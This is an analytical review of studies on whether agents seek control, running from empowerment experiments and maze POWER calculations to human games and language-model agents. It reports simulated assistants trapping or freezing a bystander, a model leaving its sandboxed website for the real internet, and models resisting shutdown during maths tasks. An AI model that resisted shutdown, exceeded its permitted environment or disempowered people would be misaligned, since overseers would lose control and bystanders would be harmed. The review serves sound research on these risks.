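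It is harder to say whether approaching objects and balancing a pole are emergent, in the sense that they arise from the agent's interaction with its world and not from its objective alone. Neither boxes nor poles appear in the formula, and the same formula gives positions near a box more empowerment if the box can move and less if it can't. The leaning pole is the best evidence for emergence, because predicting what the agent will do requires knowing which states it can reach and stay in, as well as how much empowerment each state has.

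On the other hand, the designer chooses the sensor, and that choice determines which changes count. If the position of a box counts, the agent can reach more outcomes by standing beside it, just as it can reach more from a crossing than from a corridor. Similarly, if only the pole's angle counts and the agent loses control of the angle when the pole falls, then keeping control means keeping the pole up. That sensor is therefore about as good as any for getting the agent to balance the pole without specifying balance as a goal.

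This objection is more convincing for the boxes than for the pole. A few lines of counting are enough to predict that an agent will gain from a movable box it can sense, but predicting that it will balance the pole requires simulating the dynamics. That second prediction could have failed if the push had been weaker or the horizon shorter.

Both behaviours are mainly evidence about (c). The agent with the pole avoids a trap that gravity creates, without being told which angles are traps. The experiments with the boxes and the key suggest that an agent seeking control will value useful objects, but this depends on the agent's body, since the flying agent destroyed its blocks. The experiments are evidence about (a) only where someone checks whether the preferred state is also useful for other goals, as Klyubin and colleagues did with the goal of making the pole fall to the right.

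These agents are rewarded for control, so their behaviour can't support (b), the claim that agents with ordinary goals go to states that give them control. They also have no one to take control from, so their behaviour can't support (d), the claim that it extends to taking power from people. In their 2013 survey, Salge and colleagues propose evolving agents for other objectives and checking whether their empowerment increases, which would come closer to testing (b).

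### Control taken from a bystander

*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) studies an assistant that shares a room with two simulated people, a user it is supposed to help and a bystander. The room is a five-by-five grid with walls and movable boxes. Both people walk to goal cells by planned routes, and each gets a new goal after reaching the last one. The assistant doesn't know their goals. It is rewarded for the user's empowerment, and its objective doesn't refer to the bystander.

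Yang and colleagues measured effective empowerment over three steps. They estimated how much a person's first step reveals about where that person will be three steps later, while everyone otherwise moves at random. They then added up the bystander's values over a 50-step episode, giving slightly less weight to later ones. If the total was lower than with an assistant that acted at random, they counted the bystander as disempowered.

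The experiment tested four kinds of assistant, each in 100 random layouts. For comparison, it also included assistants trained to infer the user's goal and help the user reach it, without a reward for empowerment.

| What the assistant can do | Bystander disempowered, assistant rewarded for the user's empowerment | Bystander disempowered, assistant rewarded for the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
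| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The two objectives produced clearly different rates only for the two most capable assistants. More capable assistants didn't always do more harm. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant that can move any box has more ways to help the user without getting in the bystander's way.

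The assistants reduced the bystander's control in several ways. In one layout, an assistant that could only push boxes moved them towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal cell for the rest of the episode. In another, an assistant narrowed a passage with boxes and placed itself in the gap. In a third, the bystander started out trapped in a corner, and the assistant never moved the box blocking the way out, because freeing the bystander didn't help the user.

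Freezing, the most direct method, stops the bystander from moving for three steps. During that time all its actions have the same effect, as if it were dead under the 2005 convention. Yang and colleagues think that the assistant pursuing the user's goal froze the bystander because it treated the bystander's movements as interference. The assistant that maximised the user's empowerment already expected the bystander to move at random, so it had less to gain from freezing.

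The paper's percentages include any decrease, however small, so if an assistant made no real difference to the bystander, chance alone could produce a decrease in about half the layouts. The assistant rewarded for empowerment was below that rate in three of the four conditions. Its rates therefore don't show a general tendency to disempower bystanders, although the effect in particular layouts can be large.

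The result also depends on comparing the assistant with a random one, which sometimes frees a trapped bystander by accident. An assistant that leaves the bystander in the corner therefore counts as disempowering, though it wouldn't if it were compared with an assistant that did nothing. The layouts are also atypical, because the program that generated them searched for places where boxes could trap the user and tried to keep other boxes away from the bystander's route.

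Other results are well above chance. In another 110 layouts, which varied the positions of a key and a goal, the assistant rewarded for the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106. The 96% result for freezing is equally clear, but that assistant was pursuing an ordinary goal for the user.

The study therefore shows that (d) can be true of an agent that gets no reward for taking control from others. Two conditions are enough: two people need the same space, and the agent's objective covers only one of them. The freezing result also suggests that control over a bystander can be a means to an ordinary goal, although the designers made this easy by letting the assistant freeze the bystander at any time.

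The study is weaker evidence about agents that seek power for themselves, because it rewarded the assistant for the user's control rather than its own. It doesn't test what an agent maximising its own empowerment would do to the people around it. The simulated people also never adapt to the assistant or resist it.

Whether the bystander loses out depends partly on how the designer writes the objective. In the 106 layouts, Yang and colleagues tried rewarding the assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. This raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the layouts and made no significant difference to it in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals.

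A plain sum still allows a large gain for one person to make up for another's loss. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose an objective that limits such trades. They measure each person's power W in bits, based on how many goals the person can reach and how reliably. In a simple version, the AI system tries to minimize the sum of 2^(−W) over all people. If two people have 2 bits each, this sum is 1/4 + 1/4, or 0.5. If one has 4 bits and the other has none, it is 1/16 + 1, or about 1.06, even though the total is still 4 bits. Giving the first person more power could not bring the sum below 1 while the second has none, so an assistant with this objective would have a strong reason not to leave the second person with nothing.

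## Experiments and observations on agents with other goals

In their 2013 survey, Salge and colleagues suggested evolving agents for a goal other than empowerment and measuring how their empowerment changes over generations. This avoids the main objection to empowerment agents, because the experimenter measures empowerment without rewarding it. Agents bred to find food, for example, could end up with more or less empowerment than their ancestors, since the reward guarantees neither result.

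Empowerment could rise in two ways, which bear on different links of the argument. Selection might give the agents better bodies, with sharper sensors for instance. This would support link (a), that some things help with many different goals, but the agents would not have sought empowerment. Or agents with unchanged bodies might start spending more time in places where they have more control. This would be closer to link (b), that agents with ordinary goals go to such places. An experimenter could separate the two by calculating how much empowerment the ancestors' bodies would have in the places where their descendants live.

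The experiment also needs a comparison population in which agents reproduce at random, to show how much empowerment rises without selection. Adding a sensor or a limb can't lower an agent's empowerment if everything else works as before, because empowerment is a maximum and the agent need not use the new part. If mutations tend to add parts, empowerment will therefore drift upwards even when control is useless. The experiment would also have to use many objectives, since 20 populations bred to find food still cover only one goal.

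Few studies seem to have tried anything like this. The closest either calculate how useful each position is for randomly chosen goals or measure the empowerment of trained agents.

### POWER in a maze

*Instrumental convergence in single-agent systems*, the first of three 2022 posts by Gladstone AI co-founder Edouard Harris, maps POWER across several small mazes. POWER measures how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over many possible goals. Harris's program gave every cell a random reward between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and worked out the best policy for those rewards. It repeated this for many sets of rewards and averaged the results.

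In one of the mazes, which has 31 cells, POWER was highest at the junctions and lowest in the dead ends for an agent with a discount rate of 0.01, which cares about almost nothing beyond its next step. For an agent with a discount rate of 0.99, POWER was highest in a few cells near the centre. Two junctions with the same number of exits can differ greatly in POWER for this second agent. One of them is at least ten steps from the far corner, while the other is within seven steps of every cell.

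The map for the short-sighted agent is simple enough to work out by hand. If an agent cares only about its next step and can reach n cells, its POWER is n/(n + 1), as in the lobbies behind the three doors.

| Where the agent stands | Cells it could be in after one step | POWER | One-step empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead end | 2 | 0.67 | 1.00 bits |
| Corridor | 3 | 0.75 | 1.58 bits |
| Junction of three passages | 4 | 0.80 | 2.00 bits |

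At this horizon, POWER and empowerment rank the cells in the same order because both depend only on how many cells are within reach.

Harris describes the far-sighted result as instrumental value concentrating in fewer and fewer states. This is true of the ranking, but the differences between cells also become very small, so the agent has less reason to care where it starts. A perfectly patient agent can reach its favourite cell from anywhere, so its POWER is 31/32, or about 0.97, in every cell of the maze. At a discount rate of 0.99, each extra step to the favourite cell lowers the agent's POWER by roughly 0.005, whereas the short-sighted agent's POWER is 0.13 lower at a dead end than at a junction. The colours on the maps don't show how small the far-sighted differences are, because Harris rescaled them to run from the lowest value to the highest.

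The first post calls the series' results "direct experimental evidence for the instrumental convergence thesis". But POWER is defined as an average of the best achievable values, so calculating it for a maze only works out what the definition implies for that maze. Harris computed a policy for each set of rewards using value iteration, a standard procedure that finds the optimal policy, so no agent had to discover anything. The maps also don't record where any agent went.

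This objection is right about (b), which concerns what agents do. It is weaker against (a), which concerns what would help them, because a calculation can show that. The definition of POWER doesn't mention junctions or centres, so the maps contain information about the maze. They support (a) for the goals that Harris sampled, in which every cell is equally likely to be valuable.

Harris proposed a test closer to (b), which is to follow agents with random goals through a maze, plot POWER at each cell they visit, and see whether it usually rises and then falls. The proposal was part of a reply to a reader who asked about an AI system whose only goal was to make paperclips. Harris suggested that such a system would first accumulate power and then use it to make paperclips until it had no options left, much as a male praying mantis gives up its life to mate.

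We can do a small version of this by hand in the five-cell corridor, where two-step empowerment rises from each end to the middle. There are 20 ways to choose a starting cell and a different goal cell.

| Empowerment along the way | Number of journeys |
|---|---|
| Rises, then falls | 8 |
| Only rises | 6 |
| Only falls | 6 |

Each of the 20 journeys has a reverse among them, so on average the agents gain no empowerment between start and finish. If an experimenter started every agent at an end of the corridor, empowerment would always rise at first, because the agents could only move toward the middle.

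The rise and fall is also weak evidence that agents prefer to have options, because the route to the goal often passes through the middle anyway. A more informative test would give agents two equally long routes to the same goal, one with many side passages and one with none. An agent that knew the maze perfectly would have no reason to prefer either, so a preference could appear only if something might go wrong on the way or the goal might change.

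### Two agents with unrelated goals

The later posts put two agents in the same maze, one representing a human and the other a powerful AI system. The human agent first learns the best policy for its own random rewards while the AI agent moves at random. The program then freezes the human agent's policy, and the AI agent learns the best response to it for its own rewards. This order reflects the assumption that a powerful AI system would learn much faster than people do.

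In *Instrumental convergence*, Harris and simonsdsuo (2022) applied this to the 31-cell maze, giving the two agents statistically independent rewards. They calculated each agent's POWER for every combination of positions, and then the correlation between the two. A negative correlation means that situations good for one agent tend to be bad for the other.

| Discount rate | Agents can pass through each other | Agents block each other |
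|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (short-sighted) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| 0.99 (far-sighted) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

All four correlations are negative, and the posts conclude that agents with unrelated goals will tend to compete unless someone tries to align them.

The way the experiment assigns rewards explains part of this. As Harris notes, each agent has a separate random reward for every pair of positions the two can occupy. The human agent therefore faces a new set of rewards whenever the AI agent moves. If each agent's reward depended only on its own position, agents that could pass through each other would have no effect on each other, and the correlation would be zero.

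A smaller example shows what happens to the short-sighted agents. Suppose the human agent has to choose between two cells. If the AI agent can't move, the human agent gets the higher of two random rewards, which is 0.67 on average. If the AI agent can step into either of two cells, each of the human agent's choices leads to one of two random rewards, and the human agent doesn't know which. Its best choice is then worth only 0.62 on average.

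The AI agent's options do harm the human agent here, but the harm would be the same if the AI agent moved at random, because its goal is unrelated to the human agent's rewards. The AI agent also has little to gain from the human agent's loss. In the condition without blocking, Harris and simonsdsuo found that the AI agent's POWER hardly depended on where the human agent was. "Competition" is a misleading word for this, because the AI agent is only making the human agent's rewards less predictable.

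The far-sighted agents that block each other are more relevant to link (d), that control-seeking extends to taking power from people. The maze has a dead-end corridor, and the AI agent's POWER was highest when the human agent was in that corridor and the AI agent was close enough to trap it there. The human agent's POWER was relatively low in those positions. None of the sampled goals was chosen to favour trapping the other agent, but being able to do so was useful on average.

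An agent may leave a useful option unused. To close the corridor, the AI agent has to stand at its mouth and give up its own freedom of movement. Discussing this case with a reader, Harris said that the AI agent preferred to keep its own options, although it valued being able to restrict the other agent's. The AI agent's reward also depends on the human agent's position, which gives it an unusually direct incentive to control that position. The human agent can't learn to stay out of the corridor, because its policy is frozen.

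The calculation was still worth doing, because blocking became valuable fairly abruptly somewhere above a discount rate of 0.9, which surprised the researchers. They showed only a handful of their hundreds of experiments, and Harris describes the findings as existence proofs found in "anecdotal examples rather than in a systematic investigation".

### Agents trained for points or novelty

Direct evidence for (b) has to come from agents that learned to pursue something other than control. *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration* (Lidayan, Du et al., 2026), the most recent study to measure empowerment in such agents, compares trained agents with people in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. Players look for food and water, fight monsters, collect materials and make tools. Some steps depend on others. For example, a player needs wood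 to make a pickaxe and a pickaxe to mine coal.

Lidayan and colleagues trained 13 agents with each of three rewards, for a million steps per agent. NovelD rewards reaching the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar situations, and APT rewards visiting a wide spread of situations. The third reward gives one point the first time in each episode that the agent reaches an achievement, such as making a tool, and a tenth of a point for regaining health. The study also included 24 adults, 26 children aged 8 to 12, and agents that pressed buttons at random. The people played for up to 20 minutes, with no objective and no score.

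The NovelD agents reached about as many achievements as the children, although they got no specific reward for collecting wood or making pickaxes. Making tools doesn't help a player survive in Crafter, so survival can't explain why the agents made them. The agents seem to have gathered resources as a means to something else.

However, the agents' input included their inventory. An agent that picks up its first piece of wood is in a situation it has never seen before, so a novelty reward directly rewards collecting the wood. The agent may later use the wood to make a pickaxe and reach more new situations, which would be instrumental, but the achievement scores don't distinguish between these two reasons for collecting it. The agents rewarded for achievements are no better as evidence, because they were rewarded for making the tools themselves. A cleaner experiment would reward an agent only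 for something like reaching a distant cell, and check whether it made a pickaxe when a tunnel would help.

Lidayan and colleagues also measured empowerment. They used what each player had already tried to estimate how reliably the player's next action could change what the player was facing, carrying or gaining. They then added up these estimates over every situation the player had met. Adults scored higher than all the trained agents, and the NovelD agents scored higher than the children. Empowerment rose steadily in every group during play.

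That rise isn't good evidence that the players sought control. The total covers every situation a player has met, so it tends to grow as the player sees more of the game, and a player who pressed buttons at random would also add to it. It is closer to a record of what a player has learned to do than to a measure of how much control the player has at a given moment. A test of (b) would check whether players moved to situations with more empowerment than others they could have reached just as easily.

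An older study, *Evaluating Agents without Rewards* (Matusch, Ba and Hafner, 2020), covers a wider range of rewards. The researchers recorded seven kinds of agent in three Atari games and five of those kinds in Minecraft, for a total of 26 pairs of agent and game and more than two billion steps. One kind of agent learned to score points, four used one of two exploration methods with or without points as a reward, one acted at random and one did nothing. The researchers then calculated each agent's empowerment from the recordings and found that it had a correlation of 0.41 with the game score across the 26 pairs.

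If (a) is true, we would expect a positive correlation, since agents with more control should score more. But the correlation of 0.41 is modest, and some of it is probably due to the agent that did nothing, which had the lowest value on every measure. The points-driven agent had high empowerment even in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where it scored badly.

The measure was also a poor match for the thesis. A test of instrumental convergence should measure what an agent could do, but Matusch and colleagues calculated one-step effective empowerment, which depends on the choices the agent actually makes. An expert that always makes the same best move in a given situation therefore scores zero there, while an agent that has learned nothing and tries every button may score much higher.

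Li and Dennis write in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* that training cooperative agents only on task reward can concentrate power so heavily that one agent's failure or ill will could ruin the results for the whole team. Nobody rewards these agents for concentrating power, but it might happen simply because it is efficient for one agent to do a crucial job, without any agent having sought power. The result is therefore weak evidence for (d), though the risk to the team is the same either way.

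### Two hypotheses about living things

Nobody designed animals or people to seek empowerment. Salge and colleagues set out two hypotheses about them. The evolutionary empowerment hypothesis is that natural selection tends to change organisms' bodies in ways that increase their empowerment. The behavioural empowerment hypothesis is that evolution produced organisms that act as if they were maximising their empowerment when they have no specific goal.

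The argument for the evolutionary version resembles the one about the imagined agent in complete darkness. Sensors and limbs take resources to grow and maintain, so selection should remove those that add no control. For example, fish that live in permanent darkness have no use for highly developed eyes, but they might benefit from making sounds and listening for the echoes. According to *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025), opposable thumbs greatly increased human empowerment by letting people handle many kinds of objects precisely. The paper treats control as a means of keeping the body's vital conditions stable for as long as possible.

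These examples are plausible but easy to choose after the fact. Thumbs and echolocation fit the hypothesis because they add control, and the loss of eyes fits because the eyes had stopped adding any. A trait would count against the hypothesis if it reduced an organism's control and selection favoured it anyway. The sea squirt, which digests part of its own brain, may be an example. The claim is about what evolution does on average, so one such animal doesn't refute it, and testing it requires measurements from a broad sample of species.

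The behavioural hypothesis has a similar weakness in the words "in absence of specific goals". If an animal walks into a narrow burrow, one can always say it had a specific goal, such as sleep. To test the hypothesis, a researcher must decide beforehand when an animal counts as having no goal. Salge and colleagues describe the evidence as inconclusive and suggest checking whether empowerment can predict what organisms do and whether people prefer situations with high empowerment.

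The empowerment hypothesis requires only that animals behave as if they calculated channel capacities, perhaps by following some simpler rule. This makes the hypothesis more believable but less useful as evidence for instrumental convergence. An animal could behave this way because it sees that control will help it get food, because it enjoys control, or because it has separate instincts for exploring, climbing and avoiding traps. Control is the animal's own instrumental goal only in the first case.

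### The alchemy game

The largest study of empowerment in people uses *Little Alchemy 2*, an online game in which players start with water, fire, earth and air and combine two elements at a time to try to make new ones. Fire and earth make lava, for example, and lava and sea make primordial soup. The game gives players no rewards. It has 720 elements, and only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible combinations, or about one in 75, produce anything.

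*Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game* (Brändle, Stocks and colleagues, 2023) analysed the choices of 29,493 players, who on average made 158 attempts to combine elements and ended up with 51 elements. The paper defined an element's empowerment as the number of different elements it can help to make. Combining life with clay makes a human, which leads to 83 further elements, while combining life with space makes an alien, which leads only to a UFO. A player who seeks empowerment should therefore prefer to combine life with clay.

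Brändle and colleagues compared this strategy with one guided by uncertainty, in which players favour elements they have rarely used. Players can't see the tree of combinations, so the researchers trained neural networks to predict, from the meanings of words, which combinations would work and what they would produce. They then paired each real choice with a random combination that the same player could have tried, and used a regression to test which strategy better explained the difference between the real and random choices.

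| Comparison | Coefficient for empowerment | Coefficient for uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Online players | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| Paid players, with recognisable elements | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| Paid players, with scrambled pictures and meaningless names | −0.05 | 0.09 |

The paid players took part in a smaller experiment, in which 97 people played with recognisable elements and 98 played a scrambled version with the same tree of combinations. The preference for empowering elements disappeared when players couldn't tell what the elements were, which suggests that it came from their knowledge of the world. Players who recognise the elements can guess, for example, that a human will be more useful than an alien.

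A player might also pick promising combinations simply because they are likely to work. Brändle and colleagues checked this by pairing each successful choice with a random combination that would also have succeeded, and each failure with another failure. Empowerment still helped explain the choices, but its coefficient was only 0.08. This isn't strictly comparable with 0.38, because the check used the true tree rather than the networks' predictions. The tendency to reuse recently used elements had a much larger coefficient, 1.76, partly because elements from a failed attempt stay in the play area.

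Players who had recently made empowering elements were also more likely to keep playing, whereas recent success in itself made them more likely to stop. Brändle and colleagues think they may like to "end on a high".

The findings suggest that people pay some attention to future options, but they don't show why. A player who wants to discover as many elements as possible should make a human early on as a means to that end, but so should a player who simply likes having more things to combine. The two motives are hard to tell apart in this game because options lead to new elements, which are more or less all there is to want.

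The paid experiment gives (b) a little support. Brändle and colleagues paid those players for making new elements, an ordinary goal for which empowering elements were useful. The players pursued such elements about as strongly as the unpaid players did, as (b) predicts. But the experiment tested only one goal, and making as many elements as possible is about as close as a goal can get to having as many options as possible.

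Lidayan and colleagues transcribed what players said to themselves during the Crafter game. Among the ten children who spoke enough to analyse, the share of remarks that expressed a goal, such as "I need meat!", correlated at 0.80 with their average achievement score. Ordinary goals may therefore matter more than they seem to, because if children explore by setting themselves one small goal after another, their empowerment could rise as a side effect. But ten children are too few to settle this, and successful players may just have more goals to talk about.

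### Cannell's argument about human drives

In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, Jacob Cannell goes much further than the two hypotheses, arguing that most human drives derive from empowerment.

Cannell argues that evolution had to give brains a nearer target than reproduction, one that leads towards reproduction from almost any situation, and that this target is empowerment. Evolution selects for reproduction, but people first reproduce many years after birth. If a brain goes through about 100 cycles a second, it will have completed roughly 100 billion by the age of 32. No brain could plan over so many steps by working out how each action will affect its number of descendants. On this view, the drives for power, knowledge and status, along with curiosity and even fun, are parts of empowerment or means to it. The main exceptions are sexual attraction and the feelings that bind people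 to family and allies.

One reader distinguished two ways in which people might seek status because it brings empowerment. They might innately want empowerment and learn during their lives that status helps them get it. Or they might innately want status because evolution favored that desire, since status tended to bring empowerment, which tended to bring descendants. The reader accepted the second account and rejected the first, because people and animals play and explore long before they could know that doing so will be useful. On the second account, people want fun and status as ends in themselves.

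Cannell replied that people act as if they were maximising empowerment and that evolution had produced various approximations to it. This comes close to accepting the reader's second account. If so, the human drives are final goals of the people who have them, and control was instrumental only for evolution, a process without plans. The instrumental convergence thesis predicts what an agent will do to achieve its own goals. An innate love of status shows that status helped our ancestors reproduce, which supports (a) for the goal of reproducing, but it doesn't show that an agent without this instinct would work out that it needed status.

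Cannell also cites the study of Atari games and Minecraft as evidence that empowerment "and related variations" explain human behaviour better than the game score does. Matusch and colleagues did compare their agents with human players, by checking how far the two had seen the same images. Across the 26 pairs of agent and game, the correlations with human similarity were as follows:

| Measure | Correlation with similarity to human players |
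|---|---|
| Variety of what the agent saw | 0.89 |
| Information gained about the game | 0.79 |
| Game score | 0.67 |
| Empowerment | 0.66 |

The two measures of exploration did better than the game score, but empowerment didn't. Cannell calls exploration a relative of empowerment because an agent needs to understand its world before it can control it. Salge and colleagues distinguish the two more sharply. An agent that seeks empowerment will stay where it has a lot of control, even if it knows little about the rest of the world, while a curious agent will move on.

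### Selection, enjoyment and sample size

Even if people and animals do seek control, three things limit how much this reveals about other agents.

First, natural selection would produce much of this behaviour whether or not agents in general tend to protect themselves as a means to their goals. Animals that didn't run from predators mostly died before they could breed, so the survivors' descendants run. Fear of death in animals is therefore very weak evidence for instrumental convergence, with a likelihood ratio close to 1 to 1, much like an empowerment agent's choice at a fork.

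Second, people may value control for its own sake. Lidayan and colleagues mention research by Melnikoff and others, who found that adults maximised empowerment and that this was associated with "flow", a feeling of effortless mastery. If control feels good in itself, people resemble empowerment agents, and the objection to those agents applies to them too. A researcher could test this by offering people control that can't get them anything else, such as a choice between two identical prizes. Someone who wants control only as a means should not pay for that choice.

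Third, all life on Earth comes from one evolutionary history, in which selection always favoured reproduction. A study of a thousand species would cover many different bodies and environments, but only one goal that selection rewarded. AI systems or other agents with a different origin could have goals that no organism has ever had.

A reasonable reply to the third point is that individual people pursue very different things. Some want to paint and others want to win elections, but most of them want money. Money is too recent for evolution to have given us a specific instinct for it, and Cannell remarks that people quickly learn how useful it is. This is probably the best everyday evidence for (b), because it involves learning, many goals and something that is clearly a means. But people designed money to be exchangeable for almost anything, so its usefulness for many goals is partly a result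 of that design.

A version of the alchemy game could address these limits more directly. Brändle and colleagues note that a player who wanted to make a solar cell would probably take a different path from one who wanted chicken soup. A researcher could assign each player a random target element, pay only for making that target, and record whether players make highly empowering elements along the way more often than their targets require. Some players might still do so because they enjoy having options. Giving the same task to trained agents rewarded only for the target would help show how much of the behaviour comes from the goal and how much comes from traits specific to humans.

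## Language-model agents

A language model is a program that has learned to continue text. It becomes an agent when someone connects it to tools, such as a web browser, and gives it a task. These tasks rarely mention control, and researchers can give the same model hundreds of them, which lets them vary the goal without building a new agent. That makes language-model agents better subjects than empowerment agents for testing link (b), the claim that agents with ordinary goals go to states that give them control. Their disadvantage is that no formula specifies their final goals. A model given maths problems to solve may also have the goal of obeying its user, or of playing whatever part the situation seems to call for.

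### Estimating empowerment from text

Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, gave agents ordinary tasks, recorded their actions and then calculated how much control they had exercised. Gaining control was not a goal of the tasks, and the agents never saw the measurements. This is the main difference from the experiments with empowerment agents, in which the agents acted to increase the quantity being measured.

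The quantity is effective empowerment, the information that an agent's actions do carry about later states. It is hard to calculate from text because one situation can have many descriptions. A program that counts how often each observation follows each action would treat "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" as two different states. Song and colleagues' method, called EELMA, avoids this in four steps:

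1. It cuts the recordings into triples, each with an observation, the agent's next action and an observation from some steps later. The gap is random, and short gaps are more likely than long ones.
2. A small language model turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. Two scoring programs learn to pick out the true later observation from a batch that also contains later observations from other recordings. One program sees only the present observation, and the other also sees the action.
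4. EELMA subtracts the first program's score from the second's. The average difference over all triples is the estimate.

Each difference approximates

log₂ [P(later | now, action) / P(later | now)]

which is how much more likely the later observation becomes once one knows the action. Suppose an agent on the front page of an online shop opens the list of orders half the time and the list of customers the other half. Knowing its click raises the probability of the page it reaches from 1/2 to 1, so the result is log₂ 2, or 1 bit. If the site ignored clicks, the result would be zero. It would also be zero if the agent always opened the list of orders. The variety of tasks therefore helps the measurement, although the estimator never sees the tasks themselves, because different tasks send the agent to different places from the same page.

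Song and colleagues tested EELMA in a small grid with boxes and in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between rods, where they could also calculate empowerment directly. EELMA's estimates had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 with the directly calculated values. A rank correlation compares only the order of the values, and 1 means that the orders are identical. When another model reworded the grid observations, the counting method was off by about 0.30 bits and EELMA by 0.05.

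These games also show the difference between effective empowerment and empowerment in the original sense. When Song and colleagues stopped asking the agents to reason in writing before each move, effective empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 in the puzzle. The agents had the same moves available as before, so their empowerment in the original sense hadn't changed, but they had become worse at using it.

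### Empowerment and success on websites

Because of the bound relating empowerment to average reward, Song and colleagues expected agents with higher effective empowerment to do better across many tasks. They tested this in WebArena, a set of working copies of websites, with GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o3 and Qwen2.5-32B. They also ran three sizes of Qwen2.5 on τ-bench, where agents handle customer-service requests by calling software functions. These models date from 2024 or 2025, and the best models of late 2026 are far more capable.

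| Setting | Rank correlation between effective empowerment and reward |
|---|---|
| WebArena: GitLab, Reddit and Shopping Admin, taken separately | 0.83 to 0.94 |
| WebArena: Shopping | None |
| WebArena: all 16 pairs of model and site | 0.39 |
| τ-bench: all 6 pairs of model and domain | 0.71 |

The high correlations come from only four models on each site. Four untied points cannot give a rank correlation strictly between 0.8 and 1, so these figures probably count the estimator's three training runs separately. The pooled correlations are also weaker evidence than they look, because with so few points, values as far from zero as 0.39 and 0.71 would each come up by chance about one time in seven.

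The choice of reward also makes a difference. Song and colleagues used discounted reward, which gives less credit for a success that takes more steps. The Reddit results for the three OpenAI models show what this does:

| Model | Tasks completed | Discounted reward | Effective empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15 of 106 | 0.054 | 0.71 bits |
| o3 | 18 of 105 | 0.032 | 0.39 bits |
| GPT-4o mini | 5 of 106 | 0.015 | 0.42 bits |

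The model that completed the most tasks had the least effective empowerment. GPT-4o was quicker and ranked first on both of the other measures.

In the Shopping tasks, Song and colleagues suspect that the agents could already reach the right pages but failed at reasoning about prices. On τ-bench, bigger models had more effective empowerment in the airline domain, at 0.59, 0.71 and 0.74 bits, and earned more reward. In the retail domain the order was reversed. Hardly any model succeeded there, and the smaller ones invented many different invalid function calls, each of which produced its own error message. Their actions therefore predicted what they would see next, but only by determining which error message appeared.

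On the Reddit tasks, Qwen2.5-32B left the copy of the site in 43 of 106 runs and went elsewhere on the internet, mostly to the real Reddit. It did badly at the tasks, but its measured empowerment was about as high as o3's and GPT-4o mini's because its actions determined which outside page it reached. Song and colleagues call this "jailbreaking", but also attribute it to the model confusing the copy with the real site. A monitor that treated high empowerment as a sign of power-seeking would have flagged the model for this confusion.

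Where the correlation does hold, it mostly reflects competence. An agent that reliably gets to the page it wants will earn more reward, and its actions will reveal more about where it ends up. Neither implies that the agent prefers pages with more options. If (b) is true, we would expect that preference when two routes to the goal are otherwise equally good. Song and colleagues caution that high empowerment "does not necessarily mean that the agent is power-seeking", and propose the measure as a first screen for influential behaviour.

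### The login study

In one experiment, Song and colleagues removed the automatic login from the shop's administration site, so an agent had to find the user name and password and type them in before carrying out its task. GPT-4o with one step of memory, which let it see its previous response, logged in in 137 of 182 runs. GPT-4o mini failed to log in in all 182 of its runs, and GPT-4o without memory failed in all 20.

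Typing valid login details scored an average of 0.268 bits over the runs, and typing invalid ones scored −0.094. True mutual information is never negative, and it is probably close to zero for a wrong password, which changes very little. The estimate can fall below zero because it is the difference between two learned scores whose errors don't cancel exactly. The negative score therefore reflects an estimation error of at least 0.09 bits on these actions, not a reduction in the agent's control. That error is small compared with the 0.36-bit gap between valid and invalid entries.

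Most of the reliable difference came from passwords. Valid user names also scored higher than invalid ones, but the agents typed an invalid name only 22 times, too few for a clear result. Song and colleagues suggest that the password matters more because a correct user name achieves nothing until the right password follows it.

The study is a good check of the estimator on known positive cases. Logging in gives an agent control over much more of the site, and the estimator detected this without anyone labelling logins as important. The study is much weaker as evidence about power-seeking. GPT-4o logged in, but the tasks required it, and the agents' instructions gave the address of the page that listed the passwords. GPT-4o mini's failure reflects its ability and isn't evidence that it was less interested in power.

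This is a small example of link (a), since a single login served 182 different tasks, but the designers set it up that way. A test of (b) would have to make the extra control optional. For example, researchers could give an agent a task that requires only an ordinary account, and list the administrator's password next to the ordinary one. If agents with many different tasks tended to choose the administrator's account, they would be seeking more access than they needed.

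### Resisting shutdown

The best-known tests of such unrequested behaviour concern shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) discusses the most comprehensive one, in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems. The models fetched each problem with a command. Partway through, they received a message that the next use of the command would run a script to shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems.

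The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 to allow the shutdown even if it interfered with the task left the rate at 67%. The rate fell to 2% when the instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction".

A simpler explanation than a wish to survive is that the models had two conflicting instructions and no clear indication of which took priority. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a test of this on Gemini 2.5 Pro in a similar set-up from 2025, with 1,000 runs of each version.

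| Version | Runs in which the model complied at once |
|---|---|
| Shutdown notice in the middle of the task | 7% |
| The same, with advance warning that the model must comply | 84% |
| The same, with shutdown given priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Shutdown notice after the task is finished | 100% |

The last three versions also produced full compliance from o3 and o4-mini, in 500 runs each. The definition of compliance was strict. The first row shows 7% compliance, but in the other 93% of runs the model often just tried to hand in its answers early or save its work, which isn't sabotage. The third version also specified that complying meant asking for the next task, because some models had interpreted compliance as stopping and doing nothing.

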